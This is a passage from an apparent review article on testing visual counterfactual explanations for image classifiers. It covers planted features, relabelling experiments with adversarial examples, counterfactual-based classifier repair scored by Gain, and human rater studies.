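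They also compared several sources of gradients on blond hair. The non-adversarial rate was 44.4% with the target classifier's plain gradient and 86.7% with the smooth copy. SmoothGrad, which averages the target's own gradient over several noisy versions of the image, reached 80.0% without adversarial training. Smoothing the target's own gradient thus gave most of the improvement on this task, which suggests that irregularities like the ripple were a large part of the problem. SmoothDiff, another way of smoothing the gradient, reached only 52.2%, so smoothing does not always help this much.

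### A judge trained like the guide

In the follow-up by Zeid and Bender, the copy that checks the flips is itself smoothed and trained in a similar way to the copy that guides the search. Like other robust oracles, it should be better at catching faint changes.

The same evaluation puts ACE, DiME and FastDiME at a disadvantage because they follow the target classifier's own gradients. Any change that flips the target's prediction but not a smoothed network's counts against them, even if it faithfully shows what the target responds to.

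Searching on a copy similar to the judge does not guarantee a good score. Without its diffusion model, SCE still searched on a smooth copy but reached only 41.4%, and the complete method reached only 63.9% on the vision transformer. A fairer comparison would use several judges, some smoothed and some ordinary, and report how confident the target classifier was in each counterfactual. If SCE kept its lead when ordinary judges scored images in which the classifier was equally confident, neither the choice of judge nor the distance from the boundary could explain that lead.

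### The same images after a repair

Planted features also let researchers swap classifiers and know what should change. Bender, Delzer and colleagues ran SCE on the same images before and after retraining the classifier to stop using the spurious feature. On squares, the retrained classifier averaged 94.5% accuracy over the four combinations, so it must have been using the square itself.

After the repair, SCE's counterfactuals altered the square instead of the background. On tagged faces, they altered the facial expression instead of the tag. The paper also shows a natural case, images of ovarian follicles from rats. Larger follicles are usually at a later stage of growth, but the stage depends on the layers of cells inside the follicle. SCE changed the follicle's size before the repair and the inner cells afterwards.

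These are selected examples rather than counts, but they address a weakness in DVCE that the test with the untrained network revealed. SCE's images evidently depend on which visible feature the target classifier uses, because the same image should have produced much the same counterfactual both times if the diffusion model alone determined what appeared.

### Visible plants and faint patterns

All three data sets tend to produce classifiers that rely on one simple, visible feature. When the background supplies nearly all of the evidence, a counterfactual that changes only the background leaves out very little. A method that suppresses every faint pattern is therefore not penalised on this test, although on ordinary photographs it might hide much of what the classifier uses. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a method that misses an obvious background can hardly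 be trusted to find a subtler feature.

The squares would also allow a measure of adversarial changes that needs no second network. Apart from mild random noise, four numbers describe each image: the brightness of the square, the brightness of the background, and the square's horizontal and vertical position. If the classifier's answer flips while all four stay almost the same, something else in the pixels must have caused the flip, and the measure would be the number of such cases. This would be harder on the tissue slides, because two hospitals' scanners may leave traces that people cannot see, and the oracle that identifies the hospital could respond to those traces too.

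A researcher can also plant a faint pattern, for example by raising half of the pixel values by 1/255 and lowering the other half, in a fixed random arrangement for one class and its reverse for the other. Nobody would see the pattern, but a program could detect it by multiplying each pixel value by +1 or −1, following the first class's arrangement, and adding up the results. In a 64 × 64 colour image, the pattern shifts this sum by about 48, while random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 typically shifts it by less than 6 in either direction.

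A classifier trained on such images might use both the faint pattern and a visible feature, and changing each separately would show how much the classifier relied on it. A faithful set of counterfactuals should then reflect both. SCE would probably change only the visible feature, because adversarial training makes its copy of the classifier ignore faint patterns and the diffusion model may erase them. An ordinary adversarial attack would probably change mostly the faint pattern.

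## Training new classifiers on counterfactuals

Planted features can show whether a counterfactual changes the right thing, but only if the researcher knows in advance what to look for. Researchers can also test what information the changes contain by training a new classifier on many labeled, changed images and measuring its accuracy on ordinary images. If the labels contradict what people see in the changed images, the new classifier can hardly have learned the right classes from the visible content, so the changes must have helped.

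### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues ran this test with adversarial examples:

1. Train a standard ResNet-50 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.
2. Pick a target class for each training image and take 100 gradient steps towards it, keeping the L2 size of the change at or below 0.5.
3. Replace the image's true label with the target class. A photograph that still looks like a cat may now have the label "deer".
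4. Train a new classifier on these images, then test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

In one version of the experiment, the target classes were random. In the other, the target was always the next class in the list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every deer "dog". Both versions were also run on ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes, with changes of up to 3.

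| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The next-class result is more surprising because the visible features point to the wrong answer. A classifier that had learned what cats look like would call every cat a deer and score close to zero. The new classifier gave the correct class 43.7% of the time and the next class only 16.2%, so it had learned mostly from the faint patterns that the attack added.

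As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the changes by attacking a robust classifier. Changes of this size rarely alter a robust classifier's prediction, so they should contain little information about the target class. With next-class labels, the new classifier classified only 5.8% of the test photographs correctly and assigned 65.5% to the next class, because it had learned to associate the visible features with the wrong labels.

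A counterfactual that looks identical to the original can therefore contain a real pattern of the chosen class that another network can learn.

### Disputes over the result

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several responses published in 2019, Goh found a loophole in the random version. Random labels are unrelated to what the photographs show, so an attack that shifts a visible feature even slightly towards the target class creates a correlation a new classifier can learn. Goh trained a linear model using only ten features from a robust linear classifier. It scored 23.5% on ordinary photographs after training on the random version, but 6.8% after training on the next-class version, which is worse than guessing. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total accuracy of 88%, which seems to be the ImageNet result. The total for CIFAR-10 was 63.3%. Visible features thus explain a good part of the random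 result, but there is no sign that they explain the next-class result.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and used it to label the 50,000 training images. He kept only the 18,768 images it mislabelled and trained a new network on them with those wrong labels, without altering any pixels. The new network reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace concluded that wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, and that the relabelling experiment is a special case of copying one model into another.

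In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that the second network copies the first network's features, so it would not work on real photographs if those features did not. The two experiments also differ in their labels. Wallace's labels came from the first network, while the next-class labels came from a fixed rule and therefore contain no information about any network. In the next-class experiment, that information could enter only through the perturbations.

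The most important objection for explanations came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He designed an attack that fools one network without fooling others. For an image with true class y and target class t, it minimises

loss(f(x′), t) + average over ten other networks fᵢ of loss(fᵢ(x′), y)

An ordinary L2 attack on his network also made a newly trained network choose the target class 82.5% of the time, compared with 1.7% for his attack. When he repeated the next-class experiment, training on images from the ordinary attack gave 33.2% accuracy on correctly labelled photographs, while training on images from his attack gave 2.8%. His perturbations had flipped the first network's answer in 99.3% of cases, but the second network learned nothing useful about the classes from them.

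Engstrom and colleagues accepted this result. Two counterfactuals can therefore both look unchanged even though one contains a pattern from the data and the other depends on a quirk of a single network. Researchers can tell the two kinds apart by training a new classifier on many counterfactuals of each kind.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a stricter test to non-robust features. It argues that they are less useful than natural features because a network can't learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

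### Plausible counterfactuals with the wrong labels

Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, repeated the experiment with counterfactuals designed to look like real data. For an image x and a target class t, their search minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + γ · loss(x′, t) − τ · q(x′, t) + β · ‖x′ − x‖₀

The function q estimates how typical x′ is of real images in class t. The last term counts the changed pixel values, which favours changes to few pixels.

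They used two data sets with spurious features. WaterBirds contains images of land birds and water birds, mostly against the matching background. SpuCoAnimals contains images of big dogs, mostly outdoors, and small dogs, mostly indoors. Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the combination of class and background it handles worst. In WaterBirds, the hardest combination is water birds on land, which has only 56 training images.

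| Training images | Birds, accuracy | Birds, worst group | Dogs, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 87.6% | 65.0% | 83.1% |
| L2 attack | 86.1% | 56.6% | 78.1% |
| L∞ attack | 86.0% | 61.7% | 79.4% |
| Wachter search, L2 | 88.6% | 63.0% | 79.0% |
| Plausible counterfactuals | 86.5% | 76.1% | 81.8% |

The new classifier learned a lot about the true classes from all four kinds of changed images. Training on the plausible counterfactuals also raised worst-group accuracy on birds 11 points above ordinary training, which suggests that the new classifier relied less on backgrounds. Sadiku and colleagues report that plausible counterfactuals also reduced reliance on backgrounds for the dogs compared with the attacks, but they claim an advantage over ordinary training only for the birds.

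The set-up makes the cause hard to identify. The new classifier was a pretrained ResNet-50, so it could already recognise many visual features and only had to connect them to two labels. The search also differs from the others in two ways, since it favours both realistic images and changes to few pixels. The paper magnifies the "plausible" changes 40 times to show them, so the new classifier may have learned from faint patterns in this experiment too.

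The labels are unclear as well. The paper says both that every new label differs from the true one and that the labels are random, but with two classes these can't both be true. If the labels were random, about half the images kept their correct label, and visible features could leak in the way Goh described.

The improvement on the worst group may count against the counterfactuals as explanations. The original classifier relied on backgrounds, as its 65% on the worst group shows. Faithful counterfactuals for it should contain many background patterns, and a new classifier trained on them with the target labels should learn to rely on backgrounds too. The plausible counterfactuals had the opposite effect. They may contain better information about birds because they leave out some of what the original classifier used.

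### Repairing a classifier with a teacher

In the experiments so far, each counterfactual was labeled with the class that the search targeted. In *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) instead let a teacher choose the label. Their method, CFKD, is meant to stop an existing classifier, the student, from using a spurious feature.

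Bender and colleagues illustrate it with a classifier of blond hair whose training photographs include very few blond men. A search for a change that would turn a blond woman into someone who is not blond may return a blond man, because the student treats being male as evidence against blond hair. The teacher compares the two photographs and detects no change in hair colour. The new image is therefore a false counterfactual, and it goes into the training data with the original label, "blond". The student then trains again on a set that contains more blond men.

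If the hair really changed colour, the image is a true counterfactual. The 2023 version adds it to the training data with the target label, while the 2026 version discards it.

The teacher can be a person or an oracle, here a classifier trained on data without the spurious link. The search continues past the decision boundary, to 80% confidence in the 2023 version, because training on images right on the boundary would hardly move it. Bender and colleagues decide when to stop retraining by counting how many new counterfactuals the teacher accepts as true. Ordinary validation accuracy would be misleading, since the validation images usually contain the same spurious feature.

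Gain measures the success of the repair. With A as the accuracy averaged over all combinations of class and spurious feature,

Gain = 100 × (A after − A before) / (100% − A before)

A classifier whose accuracy improves from 60% to 80% makes half as many errors, so its Gain is 50. A repair that makes the classifier worse has a negative Gain. Other methods, such as Counterfactual Training, change the training loss to get better explanations, but CFKD changes only the training data.

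### Editing one direction at a time

In October 2026, Bender and colleagues used Gain as the main score for a new method, DiDAE (Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoder). It starts from a foundation model, a large network trained on varied data for many uses, and leaves its weights unchanged. For the face photographs this is CLIP, which turns an image into a list z of 768 numbers. A dictionary then supplies directions v in this space, ideally one for each concept. The method works as follows:

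1. Compute z for the photograph, along with the noise from which a diffusion model can rebuild the photograph given z.
2. Read off the photograph's current value c along one direction v.
3. Replace c with the highest or lowest value c′ found among a set of real images, which gives z′ = z + (c′ − c)v.
4. Run the diffusion model again with the same noise and z′ instead of z.

To choose between the highest and lowest value, the program approximates the student by a linear score w · z + b. A step along v changes this score by (c′ − c)(w · v), so the program picks the value that moves the score towards the other class. It never computes a gradient of the student. On squares, DiDAE made 48 images per second, about 2,400 times as many as SCE, which searches with gradients.

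The table gives the Gain for the three data sets on which Bender and colleagues compared the methods. Figures with a ± give the average and standard deviation over four runs. The others come from one run.

| Method | Hair colour | Tissue slides | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 16.0 | −3.9 | 69.1 ± 3.5 |
| FastDiME | 13.1 ± 3.2 | 15.3 ± 3.1 | 66.3 ± 7.4 |
| SCE | 23.4 | 22.2 | 90.6 ± 1.0 |
| DiDAE | 35.5 ± 2.3 | 35.0 ± 10.0 | 77.0 ± 2.2 |

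SCE is clearly better on squares, where the two features occupy separate parts of the image and its mask can isolate them. DiDAE's lead on tissue slides is uncertain because its results varied by 10 points and SCE ran only once. Its lead on hair colour looks more solid, but DiDAE had an advantage there because Bender and colleagues fitted the two directions in its dictionary to labels for hair colour (the class) and sex (the spurious feature), while SCE had to find both through the student.

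On faces, DiDAE had the highest Gain and SCE the second highest, but fewer of DiDAE's flips transferred to a second copy of the student (82.7%, compared with 96.5% for SCE). Bender and colleagues attribute SCE's high transfer rate partly to the unnatural masks and textures described earlier. Given SCE's Gain, many of its images must still have been useful.

The choice of teacher matters as much as the choice of method. In the main comparison, the teacher was an oracle that judged every image separately. When the teacher was instead a person who gave one verdict for each direction, DiDAE's Gain in a single run stayed at about 80 on squares but fell from 32.7 to 20.9 on hair colour.

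### How much the classifier contributes

DiDAE avoids ordinary adversarial attacks on the student because it does not follow the student's gradient. For the same reason, its images reveal less about the student. For faces, the dictionary has two directions, so every counterfactual changes either hair colour or sex, and the student affects only which way the feature changes. The counterfactuals therefore test whether the student responds to two features that the researchers already suspected, and would not show if it relied on something else, such as a watermark.

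A second mode relies more on the classifier. It starts from a public dictionary of 6,144 directions, selects those that help predict the classifier's scores, and ranks them by how many decoded images flip the real classifier's prediction. An image counts only if a check with the foundation model shows that the intended feature moved in the right direction.

Bender and colleagues tested this by planting a feature. They selected training photographs so that a jet of water appeared with fireboats and not with lifeboats, and the water jet came first in the ranking. Checking the decoded images was essential because most flips in the linear approximation did not hold up on the real classifier. For the water jet, 92 of 444 flips held up, compared with only 4 of 309 for another direction.

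On unaltered ImageNet photographs, the ranking suggested that a classifier used a view along railway tracks to tell freight cars from passenger cars. CFKD then raised average accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, a Gain of 21.6. But the classifier had made only two mistakes on the 45 test photographs with tracks, so this result depends on very few images.

### Whether an invisible change teaches nothing

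Bender and colleagues argue that Gain, unlike their other scores, cannot reward a meaningless change that transfers, because "a non-semantic edit teaches the student nothing". The relabelling experiment, in which a new network learned from changes nobody could see and then recognised 43.7% of ordinary photographs, seems to contradict this, but it used different labels. Ilyas and colleagues labelled an altered cat with the attack's target class, "deer", so the faint deer patterns in the image predicted its label. A CFKD teacher who sees a cat labels the image "cat", so the same patterns indicate the wrong class.

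The student can still learn from such an image. In the example with one strong and 400 weak features, an attack can move each weak feature from 0.05 to −0.05 while leaving the strong feature almost unchanged. Suppose the teacher keeps the original label and the student trains on equal numbers of ordinary and attacked inputs. Each weak feature then averages zero across the mixture, so only the strong feature still helps predict the label. The student should learn to ignore the weak features, much as it would under adversarial training.

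Without the ordinary images, the student could learn to associate patterns with the wrong classes. Nakkiran shows this by renaming the classes in the relabelling experiment. Suppose every cat image contains faint deer patterns and is correctly labelled "cat". A network trained only on such images learns that deer patterns mean "cat", and then misclassifies real deer. He calculates that the network would systematically misclassify 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs in this way. CFKD keeps the original training data, which should prevent most of these errors.

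It is more convincing to claim only that gain should stay low if a method produces nothing but invisible changes. A photograph of a blond woman still shows a blond woman after an invisible change, so it does not supply the blond men missing from the training data. Adding it may make the student more robust, but does not directly train the student to stop using sex as a clue to hair colour. Bender and colleagues did not test this claim by running CFKD on the images from an ordinary attack.

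Their results also show that a high Gain does not require many transferable flips. On squares, DiME's flips transferred to a second copy for only 8.0% of the images, and FastDiME's for 6.9%, yet both methods had a Gain above 65. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that a few reasonable images may be enough to repair a classifier on simple data.

A faint pattern may fool an oracle teacher as well as the student. The oracle then accepts an unchanged-looking face as a true counterfactual, whereas a human teacher would reject it. Under the 2026 rule, the program discards the image, so the student learns nothing from it. Under the 2023 rule, the image would join the training data with the target label, as in the relabelling experiment, and the student could learn to rely more on the faint pattern.

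Even with a perfect teacher, images can raise Gain by correcting the training data without explaining the student. Realistic photographs of blond men would help any classifier with this fault, even one that was not used in the search. Repairing one classifier with counterfactuals made for another would show how much of the Gain depends on the explanation.

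## What human raters can and cannot show

Retraining shows whether counterfactuals are useful as training data, but explanations are meant for people. A rater can judge by looking whether a counterfactual image looks real and whether it shows the chosen class, but not whether it shows what the classifier uses, because the rater doesn't know what that is. Studies with human raters often treat these three questions as one.

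According to *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), most user studies of counterfactuals use tabular data, and their results are mixed on whether counterfactuals are useful. There are few major studies with images, and none of them tested whether people can learn that a classifier relies on patterns they cannot see.

### Ratings by machine-learning researchers

For *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, 18 machine-learning researchers looked at 94 cases, each with an L1, an L1.5 and an L2 counterfactual. They marked which images looked realistic, which had meaningful features of the chosen class, and which showed subtle but understandable changes. They could mark several images or none.

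Augustin and colleagues asked 20 researchers nearly the same questions about 44 counterfactuals. They compared their diffusion method, DVCE, with the L1.5 search and with Blended Diffusion, an image-editing method they had adapted for the comparison. None of the raters in either study worked on visual counterfactuals.

| Study and method | Realistic | Meaningful | Subtle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 raters: L1 | 23.5% | 37.5% | 34.7% |
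| 18 raters: L1.5 | 38.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% |
| 18 raters: L2 | 33.8% | 64.0% | 41.5% |
| 20 raters: DVCE | 34.7% | 62.0% | 45.0% |
| 20 raters: L1.5 | 24.6% | 48.4% | 50.6% |
| 20 raters: Blended Diffusion | 52.2% | 38.7% | 31.0% |

With 18 raters, L1.5 was significantly better than L2 on realism and subtlety and about equal on meaning. The L1.5 search did worse on realism and meaning in the other study, which used different images and alternatives and a large budget for the change. The percentages are therefore comparable only within a study.

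In the second study, raters found Blended Diffusion's images the most realistic but the least meaningful. The method sometimes barely changed the photograph. When it was supposed to turn a siamang, a kind of ape, into a gorilla, 80% of the raters called the result realistic, but only 20% saw meaningful features of a gorilla. An invisible adversarial change would probably get similar ratings. Asking raters about meaningful features can therefore expose adversarial changes that they would miss if asked only about realism.

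Both studies compare ways of searching for counterfactuals. They used a robust classifier for every image, so they do not show how people would rate counterfactuals for a standard classifier.

### Ophthalmologists and retinal images

Doctors can judge medical images more strictly than machine-learning researchers can. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) applied DVCE to photographs of the retina. The classifiers detected diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that causes small bleeds and other lesions. They used cone projection to combine the gradients of a standard and a robust classifier.

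Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers first took a test of realism. Each question showed two real photographs and one counterfactual, all meant to belong to the same class, for up to 20 seconds, and the raters had to pick out the generated image. They identified the diffusion counterfactuals 36.3% of the time, close to the one-third expected from guessing. Ophthalmologists identified 90.4% of the older sparse counterfactuals, which were made without a diffusion model, and AI researchers identified 80.6%.

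Five ophthalmologists then graded 20 real photographs and 20 diffusion counterfactuals as healthy or as diseased enough to need a referral. They gave the expected answer for 81% of the real photographs, and they graded 78% of the counterfactuals as the class that the search had aimed for. If the changes had been invisible, they would have graded the counterfactuals by their original class, and the second figure would have been closer to 20%. The changes therefore added or removed visible signs of disease, as intended.

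The comparison with real photographs is less certain than the two similar percentages make it seem. The confidence interval for the counterfactuals' score runs from about 64% to 88%. Ilanchezian and colleagues also chose only counterfactuals that more than five raters had taken for real in the first test, and three of the paper's authors were among the raters.

The results were worse for optical coherence tomography (OCT), which shows the layers of the retina in cross-section. Ophthalmologists did better than chance for every class, and identified 66.7% of the scans that the method had changed from diseased to healthy. In these scans, the method had often filled in the damaged areas without restoring the retina's normal thickness.

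One explanation Ilanchezian and colleagues consider is that the classifier learned to use texture and ignore thickness. If so, leaving the thickness unchanged was faithful to the classifier, even though it made the scan look unrealistic to a doctor. A better generator might have corrected the thickness too, which would have improved the realism score but hidden the classifier's shortcut.

The ophthalmologists did not rate images guided by the standard classifier alone. Ilanchezian and colleagues compared those images by eye with images guided by the robust classifier and by both classifiers together. The lesions that the standard classifier added were hardly noticeable. A blind rating of the same three sets would show how much of the visible disease depends on the robust classifier.

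For some uses, it may not matter where the lesions come from. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest showing patients how their disease might progress, or giving trainee doctors more examples, both of which need realistic and medically correct images. They also suggest auditing classifiers for shortcuts such as hospital logos, and for that the images have to reflect what the classifier relies on.

### How good images can hide what the classifier uses

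A rater who judges realism and class sees the original image, the changed image and perhaps the name of the chosen class. None of this depends on the classifier. The method of He and Gori for adding tumours to brain scans doesn't use a classifier, so it could score very well on both realism and class.

A strong generator makes this problem harder to notice. It can add a convincing tumour along with a faint texture that occurs with real tumours. Doctors would recognise the tumour and call the image realistic, even if only the texture had changed the classifier's answer.

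*Features of Explainability* (2022) warns that people's ratings of their own understanding may not reflect an explanation's real power, because people tend to overestimate how well they understand complex mechanisms. It describes a study in which people who received contrastive rules rated their understanding of a system higher than people who received no explanation did. But they were no better at predicting what the system would do, and they tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

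### Predicting the classifier's answers

A more direct test is to have people predict the classifier's answers. In *GANterfactual* (2022), 118 people, only eight of whom had experience in health care, predicted a pneumonia detector's answers for 12 chest X-rays. One group could move a slider to turn each X-ray gradually into its counterfactual. The other two groups saw heatmaps, made with LIME or LRP, of the regions that mattered to the classifier. The counterfactual group predicted the answers far better, by about 1.5 standard deviations.

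However, people saw the counterfactual for the same X-ray whose classification they had to predict. It nearly always showed the opposite of the classifier's answer, a clue the heatmaps didn't give. If the slider made the lungs cloudier, the counterfactual showed pneumonia, so the classifier must have called the original healthy. Anyone who knew that pneumonia looks cloudy could work this out without learning how the classifier decides.

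The participants also described in their own words what they thought the classifier relied on, and those shown counterfactuals mentioned cloudiness more often. The researchers counted this as correct because the training labels were based on cloudy areas in the lungs. They did not vary cloudiness on its own to test how much the classifier relied on it.

The generator was a CycleGAN, a pair of networks that translate images between two classes. Without any signal from the classifier, its images flipped 37.8% of the classifier's answers. Adding a training term that rewarded flips raised the share to 94.7%. The extra flips could come from more pronounced cloudiness, from faint patterns, or from both.

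In *OCTET*, Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023) removed the counterfactuals before the test so that they would not give away the answers. They explained a classifier that predicts from a street scene whether the car can turn right. They had deliberately trained it with a flaw, so that cars on the left side of the road also affected its prediction.

Forty volunteers familiar with deep learning studied 16 scenes and the classifier's answers. Half of the volunteers also saw a counterfactual for each scene. Everyone then predicted the classifier's answers for 12 new scenes without explanations. The classifier was wrong about half of the scenes in each set, so a participant who just judged whether the car could turn right would score about 50%.

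| Group | Correct predictions | Mentioned the left side |
|---|---|---|
| With counterfactuals | 70% | 65% |
| Without counterfactuals | 52.5% | 0% |

This is good evidence that counterfactuals can teach people something about a classifier. But the method was well suited to revealing this flaw, because its generator composes each scene from movable blobs, many of which correspond to cars, and cars are easy to see. The control group received no explanation, so the study does not show that counterfactuals are better than other kinds of help. Participants who saw counterfactuals still got 30% of the predictions wrong, and the results in *OCTET* cannot show whether they misunderstood a visible rule or the classifier used something the counterfactuals left out.

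### Identifying the features

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, asked people which features a classifier used, and could check the answers. They generated pictures of two abstract animals built from blocks. The position of the legs defined the class. In the training data, the animals' colour and the shape of the blocks also correlated with the class, while the background did not. After training the classifier, the researchers changed one attribute at a time to measure its effect.

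Of 240 participants, 192 gave usable answers. One group saw counterfactuals, another saw ordinary pictures sorted by the classifier's score, and a third saw "concepts", highlighted regions that correspond to patterns inside the network. Participants then marked each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant. The table shows how often they were right.

| Explanation | All five attributes | Legs | Colour | Background |
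|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Sorted pictures | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

Counterfactuals were not significantly better than sorted pictures overall. They helped people discover the roles of the legs and the colour, but made them worse at judging the background. The counterfactuals changed the background colour by only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.66 for the legs. Of the 21 people who said they had noticed the background change, 12 concluded that the background mattered and nine thought the change was too small to matter.

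Sixt and colleagues counted the background as irrelevant, although changing it flipped 2.6% of the classifier's answers, not far below the 3.9% for block shape, which they counted as relevant. Unlike block shape, the background pushed the score in no consistent direction. The size of a change in a counterfactual is therefore a poor guide to whether the classifier responds to it, and a faint change can mislead viewers about a feature's importance.

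The classifier in this study, an invertible network, generated the counterfactuals itself, so no separate generator could add features of its own. The result is therefore encouraging for invertible classifiers, but it does not directly apply to a standard classifier explained with a diffusion model. The list of five attributes also gave raters no way to report a pattern that nobody could see.

### A test for hidden features

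A study could combine this design with the faint planted pattern described earlier. Researchers would make images in which both a visible feature and the faint pattern correlate with the class, then train one classifier to rely on the visible feature, another on the faint pattern and a third on both. They would confirm what each classifier relies on by changing each feature separately, then use the same generator to make counterfactuals for all three. Each participant would study the counterfactuals for one classifier and then predict its answers for new images, with no counterfactuals shown.

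How well participants predict a classifier's answers depends on which new images they see. Suppose the visible feature and the faint pattern agree in 95% of ordinary images, and the classifier follows only the faint pattern. A participant who wrongly believes it follows the visible feature will still predict 95% of its answers correctly. If the researchers make the two features disagree in half of the test images, the same participant will be right on only 50% of them.

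The researchers would need to record participants' confidence as well as their accuracy, and to offer "it depends on something I cannot see" as an answer. Nobody can predict this classifier by looking, so even a participant who knows that it relies on something invisible scores about 50%. Accuracy alone would therefore not distinguish people whom an explanation left unsure from those it left confident and wrong, which is the more harmful result.

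The study would also need comparison groups. One group could see only pictures sorted by the classifier's answers, to test whether counterfactuals add anything to those answers. Another could see counterfactuals made for a different classifier. If this group predicted the answers of the classifier being studied as well as people who saw the right counterfactuals, the images would be helping people learn about the classes rather than the classifier.

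*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a related design for heatmaps on graphs of data over time. The researchers varied how much of the highlighted stretch overlapped with the decisive one, from 100% down to 55%, and measured how well people predicted the classifier's output. With images, researchers could vary how much of the classifier's evidence comes from the faint pattern to find the point at which realistic counterfactuals begin to mislead people.

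Studies should include ordinary adversarial examples among the explanations they test. These examples would give participants no visible rule to apply, but might rightly make them less confident in their predictions.
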